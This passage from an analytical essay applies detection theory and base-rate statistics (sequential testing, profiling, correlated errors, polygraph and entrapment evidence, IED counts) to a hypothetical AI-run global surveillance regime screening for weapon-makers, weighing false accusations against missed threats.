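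The sceptics' numbers look much less discouraging on this scale. A courtroom tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 gives only 2 bits, but ten independent pieces of evidence that weak would bring the odds to about even if one person in a million is a weapon-maker. Hank Asher's list of 1,200 possible terrorists, taken at face value, supplied 16 bits. An investigator can use more than one test, although Schneier and Rudmin were right that no realistic single test supplies 20 bits.

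*Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* explains that a search is hard when the target resembles the things around it, and that rarity alone is not enough. A metal needle in a box of black granules may be easier to find than a bamboo knitting needle in a stack of bamboo shoots. A searcher needs more bits of information to find a rarer target, and gets fewer from each look when the target resembles its surroundings.

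### Four checks in a row

Suppose the controller follows its first check with three more that are just as accurate. Each of these covers only the people the previous check flagged, and its errors are independent of those in the other checks.

| After check | Innocent people still flagged | Weapon-makers still flagged | Weapon-makers lost so far | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
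| 1 | about 80 million | 7,920 | 80 | 0.01% |
| 2 | about 800,000 | 7,841 | 159 | 1% |
| 3 | about 8,000 | 7,762 | 238 | 49% |
| 4 | about 80 | 7,685 | 315 | 99% |

After four checks, the controller has a list of about 7,765 people, all but 80 of whom are weapon-makers. The first check covers 8 billion people, and the other three add about 81 million checks between them, or 1% more. The later checks can therefore be far more expensive per person. If the third check cost a thousand times as much per person as the first, its total cost would still be only about a tenth of the first's.

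This is the best answer to Rudmin's claim of logical impossibility. His middle system flags 30,000 innocent people and 700 terrorists. One further check of this kind would leave about 300 of the innocent people and 693 of the terrorists flagged.

When the controller stops checking depends on what it plans to do with the people on its list. A government willing to lock up anyone with a 1% chance of plotting mass murder could stop after the second check, and would imprison about 800,000 innocent people. A controller that needed 99% certainty would go on to the fourth check.

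But missed weapon-makers also accumulate. Each check gives every weapon-maker still flagged a 1% chance of slipping through, so the share still flagged after k checks is 0.99^k. Four checks would miss 315 of the 8,000, nearly four times as many as one check, and ten would miss about 765. At a still-high sensitivity of 90%, four checks would miss 2,751. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one missed weapon-maker could do.

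### Letting the evidence decide when to stop

Part of this loss occurs because staged screening drops a person as soon as one check finds nothing, even if three earlier checks flagged them. Three flags are strong evidence against the person, and one negative result shouldn't cancel them.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a better rule during the Second World War, so that inspectors of military supplies could stop sampling a batch as soon as its quality was clear. In his sequential test, the investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the results so far and compares the product with two limits. The investigator decides that the person is a weapon-maker if the product is above the upper limit, clears the person if it is below the lower limit, and runs another check if it is in between.

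Let α be the chance of eventually accusing an innocent person and β the chance of eventually clearing a weapon-maker. Wald showed that the limits should be roughly

upper limit = (1 − β) / α  lower limit = β / (1 − α)

To accuse at most one innocent person in 100 million and clear at most one weapon-maker in 100, the controller sets the upper limit at 99 million and the lower limit at about 1/100. Wald's test needs the fewest checks on average of any test with the same error rates.

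With the detector in the example, a flag multiplies the odds by 99, and a pass divides them by 99 because its likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.99. One pass therefore cancels one flag, so the controller only has to track the difference between the number of flags and the number of passes. Four more flags than passes gives a ratio of 99⁴, or about 96 million, which is close to the upper limit. One more pass than flags gives 1/99, which is close to the lower limit.

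The chance of ending at each limit follows from the gambler's ruin problem, which is to find how likely a gambler is to reach a target before going broke. The table compares the simple four-stage rule with two versions of Wald's rule.

| When the controller clears a person | When it accuses a person | Innocent people accused | Weapon-makers cleared | Checks worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first pass | After four flags in a row | 80 | 315 | 8.1 billion |
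| When passes lead by one | When flags lead by four | 82 | 81 | 8.2 billion |
| When passes lead by two | When flags lead by four | 83 | about 1 | 16.3 billion |

The first version of Wald's rule catches nearly all the weapon-makers whom the later stages missed, with about 1% more work. It still misses the roughly 80 who pass the first check, because it clears them immediately. The second version checks everyone at least twice, which doubles the work, and misses about one weapon-maker worldwide.

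This result strongly supports follow-up. Repeating checks as needed reduces the detector's 80 million false alarms from a single round to 83 false accusations, with one missed threat and an average of only two checks per person. The controller could repeat the process every month and still accuse only about 1,000 innocent people a year. These figures require the errors to be independent, so that a weapon-maker missed by one check is no more likely than any other weapon-maker to be missed by the next.

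### Remembering whom the controller has cleared

A controller that can't check everybody at once has to decide whom to check next. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, found that concentrating on the people who seem most likely to be guilty can be surprisingly inefficient, depending on whether the controller keeps records.

William Press, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, assumed that exactly one of N people is an offender and that the authorities know each person's probability of being that offender, pᵢ for person i. A check always recognizes the offender. An authoritarian government can list everyone from most to least likely and check each person once, in that order. The average number of checks it needs is

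1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

where p₁ is the highest probability on the list, p₂ the next highest, and so on.

Airport security, by contrast, keeps no record of whom it has already searched and found harmless, so someone who passed a search last week can be searched again today. Press calls searching without such a record the democratic strategy. If each search falls on person i with probability qᵢ, it takes 1/qᵢ searches on average to reach that person, so the average number needed to find the offender is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over the whole population.

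Searching people in proportion to their risk means setting qᵢ = pᵢ. Every term in the sum is then 1, so the total is N, the same as for searching people at random. The gain from searching high-risk people more often disappears because the screener keeps searching the same innocent members of that group. The best policy without records is to make qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so that someone with nine times the risk is searched three times as often. As Press put it in Scientific American's *Face Value*, profiling would work better in a weakened form.

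To see how much the records help, suppose a town of 10,000 people has one weapon-maker. That person is equally likely to be one of the town's 100 machinists or one of the other 9,900 residents.

| Policy | Average number of checks to find the weapon-maker |
|---|---|
| Check machinists first, then everyone else, each person once | about 2,550 |
| No records, searches in proportion to the square root of risk | about 5,995 |
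| No records, searches in proportion to risk | 10,000 |
| No records, random searches | 10,000 |

Searching in proportion to risk takes an average of 200 searches if the weapon-maker is a machinist and 19,800 if not. The second figure is so high because half the searches go to machinists the screener has already checked.

Press also considered a check that sometimes fails to recognize the offender. Even a government with perfect records must then return to people it has already checked, so its advantage over the square-root policy shrinks. Without records, the best policy is to search more often where offenders are harder to recognize. If a check recognizes a guilty person i with probability sᵢ, the best qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ. A controller would therefore spend more time on workshops where its detector works poorly.

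The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng thought Press had solved the wrong problem for airports. In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012), he pointed out that minimizing the average number of searches makes sense only if the offender keeps coming back. Airports have to stop a terrorist with a bomb the first time. The aim is therefore to minimize the chance of escape, and with capacity for M searches, the best policy is to search the M people with the highest risk.

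In Meng's example, one of 880 passengers is a terrorist, and a checkpoint can search 220 of them. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and 640 each have about a 0.016% chance. Random searches miss the terrorist 75% of the time, the square-root policy 34% of the time, and searching the 220 riskiest passengers 15% of the time.

Meng also analyzed the intermediate case, in which the authorities get L rounds of searches without records and need to succeed in at least one. The chance of escape is the sum of (1 − qᵢ)^L × pᵢ. As L grows, the policy that minimizes this gets closer to searching everyone equally often. For a controller, L is the number of search rounds it can complete before the weapon is usable. The controller can therefore check people almost equally often if the weapon takes a year to build, but needs to concentrate on likely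 suspects if it takes an afternoon.

A controller with unlimited follow-up avoids this dilemma because it can check everyone every time. Like Press's authoritarian government, it also has a perfect memory, but its records save work only while a clearance stays valid, and a person cleared in March can start making a weapon in April.

### What the watching would cost

Patel estimates the cost of watching America through its existing cameras. He assumes that there are 100 million of them and that an AI model would process one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame would take 1,000 tokens, the units in which such models process text and images. At ten cents per million tokens, the total is about $30 billion a year.

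The multiplication is right (the exact figure is $31.5 billion), but the number of cameras may be too high. In a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, employees of OpenAI and Google put the number at about 70 million for 2018, which would reduce the bill to $22 billion. The frame rate matters more. At one frame per second instead of one every ten seconds, 100 million cameras would cost $315 billion a year. None of these figures includes the cost of follow-up.

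Cameras in shops and car parks also record very little of what people do in their workshops. If everyone in the world wore a camera instead, processing the pictures alone would cost $315 per person a year under Patel's assumptions, or $2.5 trillion for 8 billion people. That is a little over twice the $140 per person in the neck-monitor thought experiment.

Patel expects the cost to fall quickly. He says a given level of AI capability becomes ten times cheaper every year, which would take his American bill to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. Computer hardware has never become cheaper nearly that fast. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so a tenfold fall takes 4 to 13 years. The rest of Patel's decline would have to come from models that do the same work with less computation, or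 from sellers accepting lower profits, and neither can continue indefinitely. But the controller needs only one tenfold fall, which would bring the cost of a camera on every person down to about $32 a year, well below $140.

Having a human-level AI watch each person is much more expensive. In 2022, according to Finnveden and colleagues, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight specialized AI chips with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. Running one such watcher continuously would cost about $88,000 a year, and running 8 billion would cost about $700 trillion, around six times what the world produces in a year. There were only enough chips for a few million watchers at most. For the total to fall to $1 trillion, the price would have to fall 700-fold, which would take between 11 and 37 years at historical rates. Finnveden and colleagues expect advanced AI to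 speed up this decline and make the world much richer, so that constant surveillance would eventually take only a small fraction of the world's productive capacity.

Staged screening makes the wait unnecessary. If a cheap detector checks everyone first and human-level watchers follow only the people it flags, the controller needs 80 million watchers instead of 8 billion, at $7 trillion a year in 2022 prices. Two cheap checks reduce that to about 808,000 watchers and $71 billion a year, and three reduce it to fewer than 16,000 watchers and $1.4 billion a year.

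## The case that the limit becomes a choice between intrusion and missed threats

Additional checks help only if their errors are independent. If a second check flags the same innocent people as the first, the controller learns nothing from it. Proponents of the third position accept that a superintelligent controller could run as many checks as it wants, but they deny that more checking always produces more evidence, or produces it in time. When it doesn't, the controller must either act against innocent people or let some weapon-makers finish their weapons.

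No single author appears to have set out this whole position. It combines detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, with critics' objections to total surveillance. Pollanen comes close, though only for courtroom tools, by calling their limit "a constraint on information, not equity".

### When weapon-makers and innocent people leave the same records

If a machinist making a pump and another making a weapon have so far left identical records, any rule that flags one also flags the other. A faster computer doesn't help, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

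The records of weapon-makers and innocent people usually overlap only partly. In the invented example below, the controller knows only what people buy. Each group's column is a distribution, which lists every possible record and the share of the group that leaves it.

| Record | Weapon-makers | Innocent people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop purchases | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Ordinary workshop purchases | 60% | 9.9% | 6 |
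| An unusual combination of purchases | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a proof that the best rule flags the records with the highest likelihood ratio first and works downwards. No other rule catches more weapon-makers at the same false-positive rate. This rule's results at every possible threshold form the Neyman-Pearson frontier, the best that any detector can do with those records. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, point out that the frontier is the best possible ROC curve turned upside down. An ROC curve is the standard plot of a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate.

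In the example, a controller that flags only the unusual combination catches 30% of weapon-makers and flags 0.1% of innocent people. With 8,000 weapon-makers among 8 billion people, it catches 2,400 weapon-makers and flags 8 million innocent people. If it also flags ordinary workshop purchases, it catches 7,200 weapon-makers and flags 800 million innocent people. To catch the last 800, it has to flag everybody. It can get results between these by flagging some people at random, but no analysis of the same purchases will do better.

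A single number, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are. To calculate it, take each record that is more common among weapon-makers, subtract the innocent share from the weapon-makers' share, and add up the differences. Here that gives 50.1 + 29.9 = 80 percentage points. The distance is zero if both groups leave the same records in the same proportions, and 100 points if they have no records in common. For any detector,

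sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Flagging a record adds the share of weapon-makers who have that record to the sensitivity, and the share of innocent people who have it to the false-positive rate. The gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate is therefore largest when the controller flags exactly the records that are more common among weapon-makers. If the distance between the two groups' distributions is zero, every detector flags the same proportion of both groups and is no better than guessing. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains that a test can avoid all errors only if the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

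This bound is too generous when weapon-makers are rare. The detector in the one-per-million example has a gap of 98 points, yet nearly all its flags are wrong. Mullhaupt and Peng also give a family of stricter bounds, which in the notation of Bayes' rule are

s − γq ≤ E(γ)

where γ is a weight on false positives. E(γ) is the total variation calculation again, except that it subtracts γ times the innocent share from the weapon-makers' share of each record, and counts only the positive results. Setting γ to 999,999, the number of innocent people per weapon-maker, gives every innocent person the same weight as every weapon-maker. In the example, no record has a likelihood ratio above 300, so E(γ) is zero. However the controller uses these records, it can't flag more weapon-makers than innocent people.

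Supporters of unlimited follow-up can reply that the controller should collect more records. They are mathematically right, provided the new records are independent of the old. Another measure of overlap, the Hellinger affinity, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. It is calculated by multiplying the two shares for each record, taking the square root and adding up the results. In the example it is 0.56. For n independent sets of records, it is 0.56ⁿ, so the overlap shrinks quickly. By Mullhaupt and Peng's bounds, reaching 99% sensitivity with a false-positive rate of one in a million would take at least four such sets, and 15 would certainly be enough.

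But if the affinity is exactly 1, it stays at 1 however many sets the controller collects. The information argument is therefore conclusive only when weapon-makers and innocent people look the same in everything the controller can observe. When they differ a little, whether the controller can tell them apart depends on whether it can find fresh evidence of the difference.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

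A controller with fixed evidence still has to pick a threshold, as American security agencies have had to do with the polygraph, or lie detector. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what would happen if 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, took the test. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council's committee thought no real polygraph was likely to be that accurate.

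| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High, to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

With the low threshold, investigators must find eight spies among 1,606 people. Raising the threshold cuts the number to investigate to 41, but eight spies then pass and remain free to do damage. The committee called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen their employees.

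Failing the same test is much better evidence of guilt when half of the people taking it are guilty. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. A controller that used this test on 8 billion people, 8,000 of them weapon-makers, could set the threshold to catch 6,400 weapon-makers and flag about 1.3 billion innocent people, or to catch 1,600 and flag about 31 million.

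The National Research Council committee found signs that several agencies had chosen to accept missing spies. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations, about 3%, had produced significant responses or substantive information. The committee thought that with so few positive results, most major security threats would pass the test. The CIA had the opposite problem. At one time it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years, and badly damaged morale.

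The committee also believed that many agency officials trusted a pass too much, regarding anyone who passed as cleared. In its example, one in 1,000 of the employees tested is a spy. Among those who pass at the high threshold, about one in 1,245 is still a spy.

### Checks that repeat the same mistake

Giving everyone a second polygraph might not help much. Anxiety about the test can produce the same bodily reactions as lying, and there is some evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups may react in ways that resemble deception. Someone who fails for one of these reasons is likely to fail the second test too.

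Workshop monitoring could have the same problem. Suppose one innocent person in 10,000 looks suspicious at every stage, such as a machinist who takes on odd private jobs or a chemist with a laboratory at home. That would be about 800,000 people worldwide. For everyone else, suppose the four checks err independently, as in the example that ended with 99% of flags correct.

| After check | Innocent people still flagged | Weapon-makers still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
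|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 80.8 million | 7,920 | 0.01% |
| 2 | about 1.6 million | 7,841 | 0.5% |
| 3 | about 808,000 | 7,762 | 1% |
| 4 | about 800,000 | 7,685 | 1% |
| 10 | about 800,000 | 7,235 | 0.9% |

The first two checks work nearly as well as before, but the fourth adds almost nothing. By the tenth, further checks only make the controller miss more weapon-makers. The false-positive rate of the whole series can never fall below one in 10,000, so its likelihood ratio can never exceed 10,000. A ratio of 10,000 is about 13 bits of evidence, which is short of the 20 bits needed to reach even odds.

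A trial of any one check would give little warning of this, because the 800,000 people raise its false-positive rate only from 1% to about 1.01%. After four flags, a controller that wrongly assumed the checks were independent would calculate that each person left on its list was about 99% likely to be a weapon-maker, when the true figure was about 1%. Wald's sequential test would not correct the mistake, because it multiplies the same misleading likelihood ratios.

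Errors can repeat for weapon-makers too. If one in 20 looks innocent at every stage, 400 of the 8,000 will pass however often the controller checks them. When errors were independent, the best version of Wald's rule missed about one weapon-maker.

Differences between groups also carry over from one check to the next. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent residents. Heavier surveillance makes residents of the second four times as likely to match each attribute. A system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes would flag about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second.

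Staged screening widens the gap. If the controller ran four such checks, each with a new set of 100 attributes, about 1,090 innocent people in the second neighbourhood would fail all four, while almost certainly nobody in the first would.

Comparing people only with others in the same neighbourhood or trade would protect innocent people in groups with many false alarms. It would also make weapon-makers in those groups harder to find, unless the controller learned which attributes distinguish them from their neighbours. In Pollanen's example, raising the second neighbourhood's threshold from three matches to six would cut its false-positive rate from 32% to about 1.7%, close to the first neighbourhood's. But a weapon-maker who lived there could then match five attributes without being flagged.

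Second opinions help only if they are independent. The National Research Council committee explained that averaging the independent judgements of several polygraph examiners cancels out their individual quirks. If each examiner sees the previous result first, they will agree more often, but their final judgement will probably be less accurate. Detailed scoring instructions can also reduce accuracy if they are wrong, because every examiner then makes the same error. A controller that used many copies of one AI model as investigators would run this risk, since the copies could all misread a record in the same way and agree that a harmless chemist was dangerous.

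The controller could assign each of the 800,000 a permanent watcher instead of arresting them, and this would be affordable on the cost estimates given earlier. But then follow-up would never end, and these people would spend their lives under closer observation than their neighbours because of an unusual job or hobby.

### Weapons finished before the evidence arrives

By watching for longer, the controller can tell apart two similar machinists, since the pump and the weapon eventually look different. This helps only if the difference appears while the controller can still act. If a fifth of the 8,000 weapon-makers finish before the evidence against them is strong enough, the controller misses 1,600. More computing power wouldn't reduce that number, because the controller could analyse each purchase faster but would still have to wait for the next one.

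Acting on weaker evidence saves time but intrudes on more innocent people. Suppose each of the four checks has to wait for people to do something new, and another 400 weapon-makers finish before each check. Suppose also that fast workers are as easy to detect as slow ones. The table shows what happens if we act after one, two, three or four checks. Missed weapon-makers include both those who finish before we act and those whom a check wrongly clears.

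| Controller acts after check | Weapon-makers missed | Innocent people it acts against, if errors are independent | Innocent people it acts against, if one in 10,000 always looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | about 80 million | about 80.8 million |
| 2 | 943 | about 800,000 | about 1.6 million |
| 3 | 1,402 | about 8,000 | about 808,000 |
| 4 | 1,852 | about 80 | about 800,000 |

Waiting for the third check instead of acting after the second spares nearly 800,000 innocent people but lets 459 more weapon-makers escape. Waiting for the fourth spares only about 8,000 more innocent people and lets another 450 weapon-makers escape. Where to stop depends on how the controller values each kind of error. When the checks share errors, no amount of waiting brings the number of innocent people affected below 800,000.

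Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for 15 years. The National Research Council committee judged that if he had taken three polygraph tests in that time, he would probably have done considerable damage before any of them caught him, even if he hadn't tried to cheat. If each test catches 20% of such spies, as at the committee's high threshold, and the errors are independent, three tests together catch 49%.

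Hanssen's employers rarely tested people, and a controller that watched everyone continuously would lose much less time. If a dangerous weapon takes a year to make and starts to look unusual after a month, the deadline hardly matters. The argument has force when the work is quick, or when it looks ordinary until near the end. Only evidence can show how often real preparations are like that.

The controller could also delay a delivery, lock a machine or keep someone away from a workshop while it investigates. To be useful, these measures must begin before the controller knows who is guilty, so most of the people they affect will be innocent.

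### Getting better evidence

So far, the controller has mostly watched and waited, but a powerful one can also enter people's homes, inspect what they are making, question them, or set up a test. Doctors can follow a blood test with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy. The National Research Council committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, but a search of the workshop might serve as one for a suspected weapon-maker.

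Searching homes can improve the Neyman-Pearson frontier because it adds new information to each person's record. The new frontier can't be worse than the old one, since the controller can always ignore what the search found, and it is better if weapon-makers' homes and innocent people's homes contain different things. Analyzing the same purchase records again adds no new information, so it can't move the frontier.

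Adding a home search to the example with three kinds of purchase record shows the tradeoff between intrusion and missed threats. Suppose the search correctly identifies nine out of ten weapon-makers and wrongly flags one in 100,000 innocent people. Its likelihood ratio is then 90,000, far higher than that of any of the purchase records.

| Whose homes the controller searches | Innocent people searched | Weapon-makers found | Weapon-makers missed | Innocent people wrongly accused |
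|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the unusual combination of purchases | about 8 million | 2,160 | 5,840 | about 80 |
| Everyone with workshop purchases | about 800 million | 6,480 | 1,520 | about 8,000 |
| Everyone | about 8 billion | 7,200 | 800 | about 80,000 |

Searching people leads to far fewer wrongful accusations than acting on purchases alone. In the first row, 96% of accusations are correct, but the controller searches 8 million innocent people and still misses nearly three-quarters of the weapon-makers. Finding most of the others means searching a tenth of humanity. The controller now has to trade missed threats against searches instead of against false accusations.

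Privacy researchers in computer science use the same curve to define privacy as a limit on the best possible detector. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) deals with a way of training AI models on personal data while limiting what anyone can learn about one person. One form of the guarantee, called f-DP, sets a trade-off between false positives and misses that no one can beat when trying to tell apart two sets of data, such as one with a particular person's records and one without. By the same reasoning, evidence that makes it easier to tell a weapon-maker from an innocent machinist also reveals more about what the innocent machinist is doing.

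Some ways of improving accuracy are less unpleasant than others. A scanner that reveals only forbidden objects intrudes less than an officer who empties a drawer, and an AI that inspected a workshop and kept no record might bother its owner very little. This is the weakest point of the third position, because the mathematics limits what the controller can learn from given evidence but sets no minimum on the harm of collecting more. Critics of total surveillance reply that even a well-behaved watcher discourages unusual ideas and erodes trust between people. How heavily the controller should count such harms is a separate question.

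Questioning works best when examiners have something specific to ask about. The National Research Council committee thought that prisoners captured in Afghanistan in 2001 might reveal membership of al-Qaeda by recognizing details of its training camps that few outsiders knew. In routine screening, examiners have no particular event to ask about, so they ask general questions, and even an honest person may be unsure whether the true answer is yes or no. A controller could ask suspects about technical details that weapon-makers need to know, but innocent chemists and machinists would know many of them too.

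### Offering suspects the chance to commit the crime

Undercover agents can get specific evidence without waiting for a suspect to produce it. They offer the suspect help with a crime, such as money, materials or a partner, and see whether the suspect accepts. This can give a controller evidence that ordinary records don't contain, before the suspect has made a usable weapon. An innocent chemist who looks suspicious on paper can dispel the suspicion by refusing the offer.

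Accepting an offer shows how a person responds to it, but the controller wants to know what that person would do without it. Suppose agents make offers to the 800,000 innocent people and 7,685 weapon-makers who remain after four checks with shared errors, and 90% of the weapon-makers accept. If one innocent person in 1,000 also accepts, about nine in ten of those who accept were already making weapons. If persistent persuasion raises the rate among innocent people to one in 100, that share falls below half. At one in 20, the operation catches about 6,900 existing weapon-makers and recruits 40,000 new ones.

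Unlike a blood test, which doesn't give a healthy patient the disease when its result is wrong, a sting can turn an innocent person into an offender. The controller may never notice that this has happened. Once the recruits begin work they really are weapon-makers, so every arrest looks like a success. More pressure then produces more arrests, which seem to confirm that the threat was large and the pressure was necessary.

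American terrorism cases since 2001 suggest how serious this is. In American law, entrapment is a defence for people whom the government induced to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2015) looked for signs of it in a large set of prosecutions. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, 317 of 580 cases involved an informant or undercover agent, and most of those showed signs of entrapment. The same article cites an earlier count by the journalist Trevor Aaronson, who found that 49 of 158 defendants charged after FBI stings had joined plots started by a provocateur the bureau controlled.

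Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk begin their article with the case of James Cromitie. The judge, Colleen McMahon, described him as incapable of committing an act of terrorism on his own, and wrote that "only the government could have made a terrorist out of Mr. Cromitie". If she was right, the sting produced a false alarm, because Cromitie posed no such threat until the government supplied the plot. In other cases, informants offered reluctant defendants hundreds of thousands of dollars or pestered them until they agreed.

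People disagree sharply about how typical such cases are. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk cite one report that put the share of terrorism prosecutions involving "real" terrorism at only 1%, while some defenders of the government come close to denying that entrapment is possible in a terrorism case. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's own evidence falls between these extremes. Signs of entrapment don't prove that a defendant would otherwise have done nothing, and some stings probably did stop dangerous people. A database of prosecutions leaves out everyone who refused an offer. It can show that stings sometimes draw in people who might have remained harmless, but not what share of innocent people would accept an offer, which is the false-positive rate that a controller would need.

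Courts have corrected few of these errors. Norris (2019) reports that the entrapment defence has usually failed despite compelling claims, and quotes Human Rights Watch's conclusion that FBI operations "created terrorists out of law-abiding individuals". But Norris (2020) explains in *How Entrapment Still Matters* that entrapment claims have contributed to some acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences, and that prosecutors have dropped charges to avoid losing a retrial.

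Prosecutors have also used defendants' earlier social media posts to argue that they were inclined towards terrorism before the sting. If agents chose a target because of those posts, the posts count twice, as the reason for the sting and as support for its result. The two stages can then share an error, because someone who says offensive things online may look dangerous at both for the same innocent reason.

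Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk recommend that the authorities concentrate on passive surveillance, and that the law require reasonable suspicion of criminal activity before agents induce anyone to commit a crime. They would also base the entrapment defence on the realistic likelihood that the defendant would have offended without the government's prompting. A controller that followed this advice would create fewer weapon-makers, but it would have to wait for suspects to act on their own, and some would finish their weapons before it stopped them.

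## How rare weapon-makers would be, and how monitoring changes their number

The running example's rate of one weapon-maker per million people was only an illustration. The closest real figures are official counts of home-made bombs, from one country at peace and one under occupation. The occupied country had about 500 times as many bombs per person. The base rate may also depend on the controller, because how it treats the people it flags can change how many take up arms.

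### Home-made bombs in peacetime

The annual *Explosives Incident Report (EIR)* (2025) from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives lists 254 bombings for the year, 92 of them with improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or home-made bombs. It also lists 690 incidents in which someone recovered an IED. In a country of about 340 million people, that is 0.75 bombings per million, and 2.3 IEDs exploded or recovered per million. If each incident represented one weapon-maker, the running example would be about right.

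But the number of incidents can differ from the number of people involved, because one person can plant several bombs and several people can work on one. Neither count includes someone who builds a bomb but never uses it or attracts attention. If nine in ten makers were like that, the true rate would be about 23 per million.

The count also depends on which agencies report. Federal agencies must report suspected bombings to ATF, while state and local agencies may choose to. In 2025 the count was 91 bombings in Arizona and 39 in California, although California has about five times as many people. A few prolific bombers or more diligent reporting in Arizona could explain the difference.

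The number of weapon-makers also depends on which weapons are forbidden. ATF counts 8,523 recoveries of all kinds, or 25 per million people, but most of these involved commercial or military explosives, fireworks, ammunition or inert items. By contrast, *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* found 110 cases of federal charges linked to terrorist IEDs between 2009 and 2024, which is about seven a year, or one per 50 million people. A controller that forbade only weapons able to threaten it might face even fewer cases.

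### Insurgents and bombs in occupied Iraq

The rate can be much higher, as it was in Iraq after the American-led invasion of 2003. *Assessing the Iraqi Insurgency (Part I)* (White, 2005) reports that American and Iraqi officials' estimates of the number of insurgents ranged from 3,500 to 200,000. General John Abizaid, who led American forces in the region, put the number at less than a tenth of one per cent of the population. An analysis by the Washington Institute, a think tank, reports that he thought it could be as high as 20,000 but was probably lower.

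Bombs were easier to count. The head of the Pentagon's counter-IED organization said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JIEDDO Winning “Strategic” IED Fight* that Iraq had about 2,800 IED incidents a month in late 2006, including bombs that did no harm. The table uses a population of 28.8 million for Iraq.

| What officials or researchers counted | Number | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| US federal terrorism cases involving IEDs, yearly average | about 7 | 0.02 |
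| US bombings, 2025 | 254 | 0.75 |
| US IEDs exploded or recovered, 2025 | 782 | 2.3 |
| Iraqi insurgents, lowest estimate | 3,500 | about 120 |
| Iraqi insurgents, Abizaid's upper figure | 20,000 | about 690 |
| Iraqi IED incidents, late 2006, as a yearly rate | 33,600 | about 1,170 |
| Iraqi insurgents, highest estimate | 200,000 | about 6,900 |

The Iraqi figures cluster around one per thousand, which is a fair rate for armed resistance as a whole but probably overstates the number of people making weapons in the strict sense. Many insurgents carried rifles, raised money or planted bombs that others had built. If each bomb-maker built one bomb a week, about 650 of them, or only 22 per million people, could account for every IED incident in the table.

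The disagreement among officials also affects how likely a flagged person would have been to be an insurgent. If the occupiers had used the detector from the running example, with its likelihood ratio of 99, a flagged Iraqi would have had about a 1% chance of being an insurgent on the lowest estimate and a 41% chance on the highest.

### One weapon-maker per thousand

If one person in 1,000 were a weapon-maker, the world would have 8 million of them instead of 8,000. The table uses the same four independent checks as before.

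| After check | Innocent people still flagged | Weapon-makers still flagged | Weapon-makers lost so far | Share of flags that are correct | The same share at one per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 80 million | 7.92 million | 80,000 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 2 | about 800,000 | 7.84 million | about 159,000 | 91% | 1% |
| 3 | about 8,000 | 7.76 million | about 238,000 | 99.9% | 49% |
| 4 | about 80 | 7.68 million | about 315,000 | 99.999% | 99% |

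When resistance is widespread, a flagged person is much more likely to be a weapon-maker, and two checks are now nearly as effective as four. Errors shared across the checks also matter less. If one innocent person in 10,000 looks suspicious at every stage, about 91% of the people left after four checks are still weapon-makers, compared with 1% in the original example.

The number of missed threats grows in proportion to the number of weapon-makers, so four checks miss 315,000 of them instead of 315. Wald's sequential test would cut that to about 800 if it cleared people only once they had passed two more checks than they had failed, but only if the errors are independent. If one weapon-maker in 20 looks innocent at every check, 400,000 get through whatever rule the controller uses.

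When weapon-makers are more common, a flag is more likely to be correct, but each check still flags almost exactly as many innocent people, because nearly everyone is still innocent. A fixed standard of proof then protects innocent people less, because it is met after fewer checks. Suppose the controller acts as soon as 90% of its flags are correct. If one person in a million is a weapon-maker, it has to wait for the fourth check, and it acts against about 80 innocent people. If one in 1,000 is, it can act after the second check, and it acts against about 800,000.

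### Mistaking harmless people for a resistance

A controller that doesn't know the base rate could try to work it out from its own flags. If it flags a share f of the population, then f = πs + (1 − π)q in the notation of Bayes' rule. Rearranging gives

π = (f − q) / (s − q)

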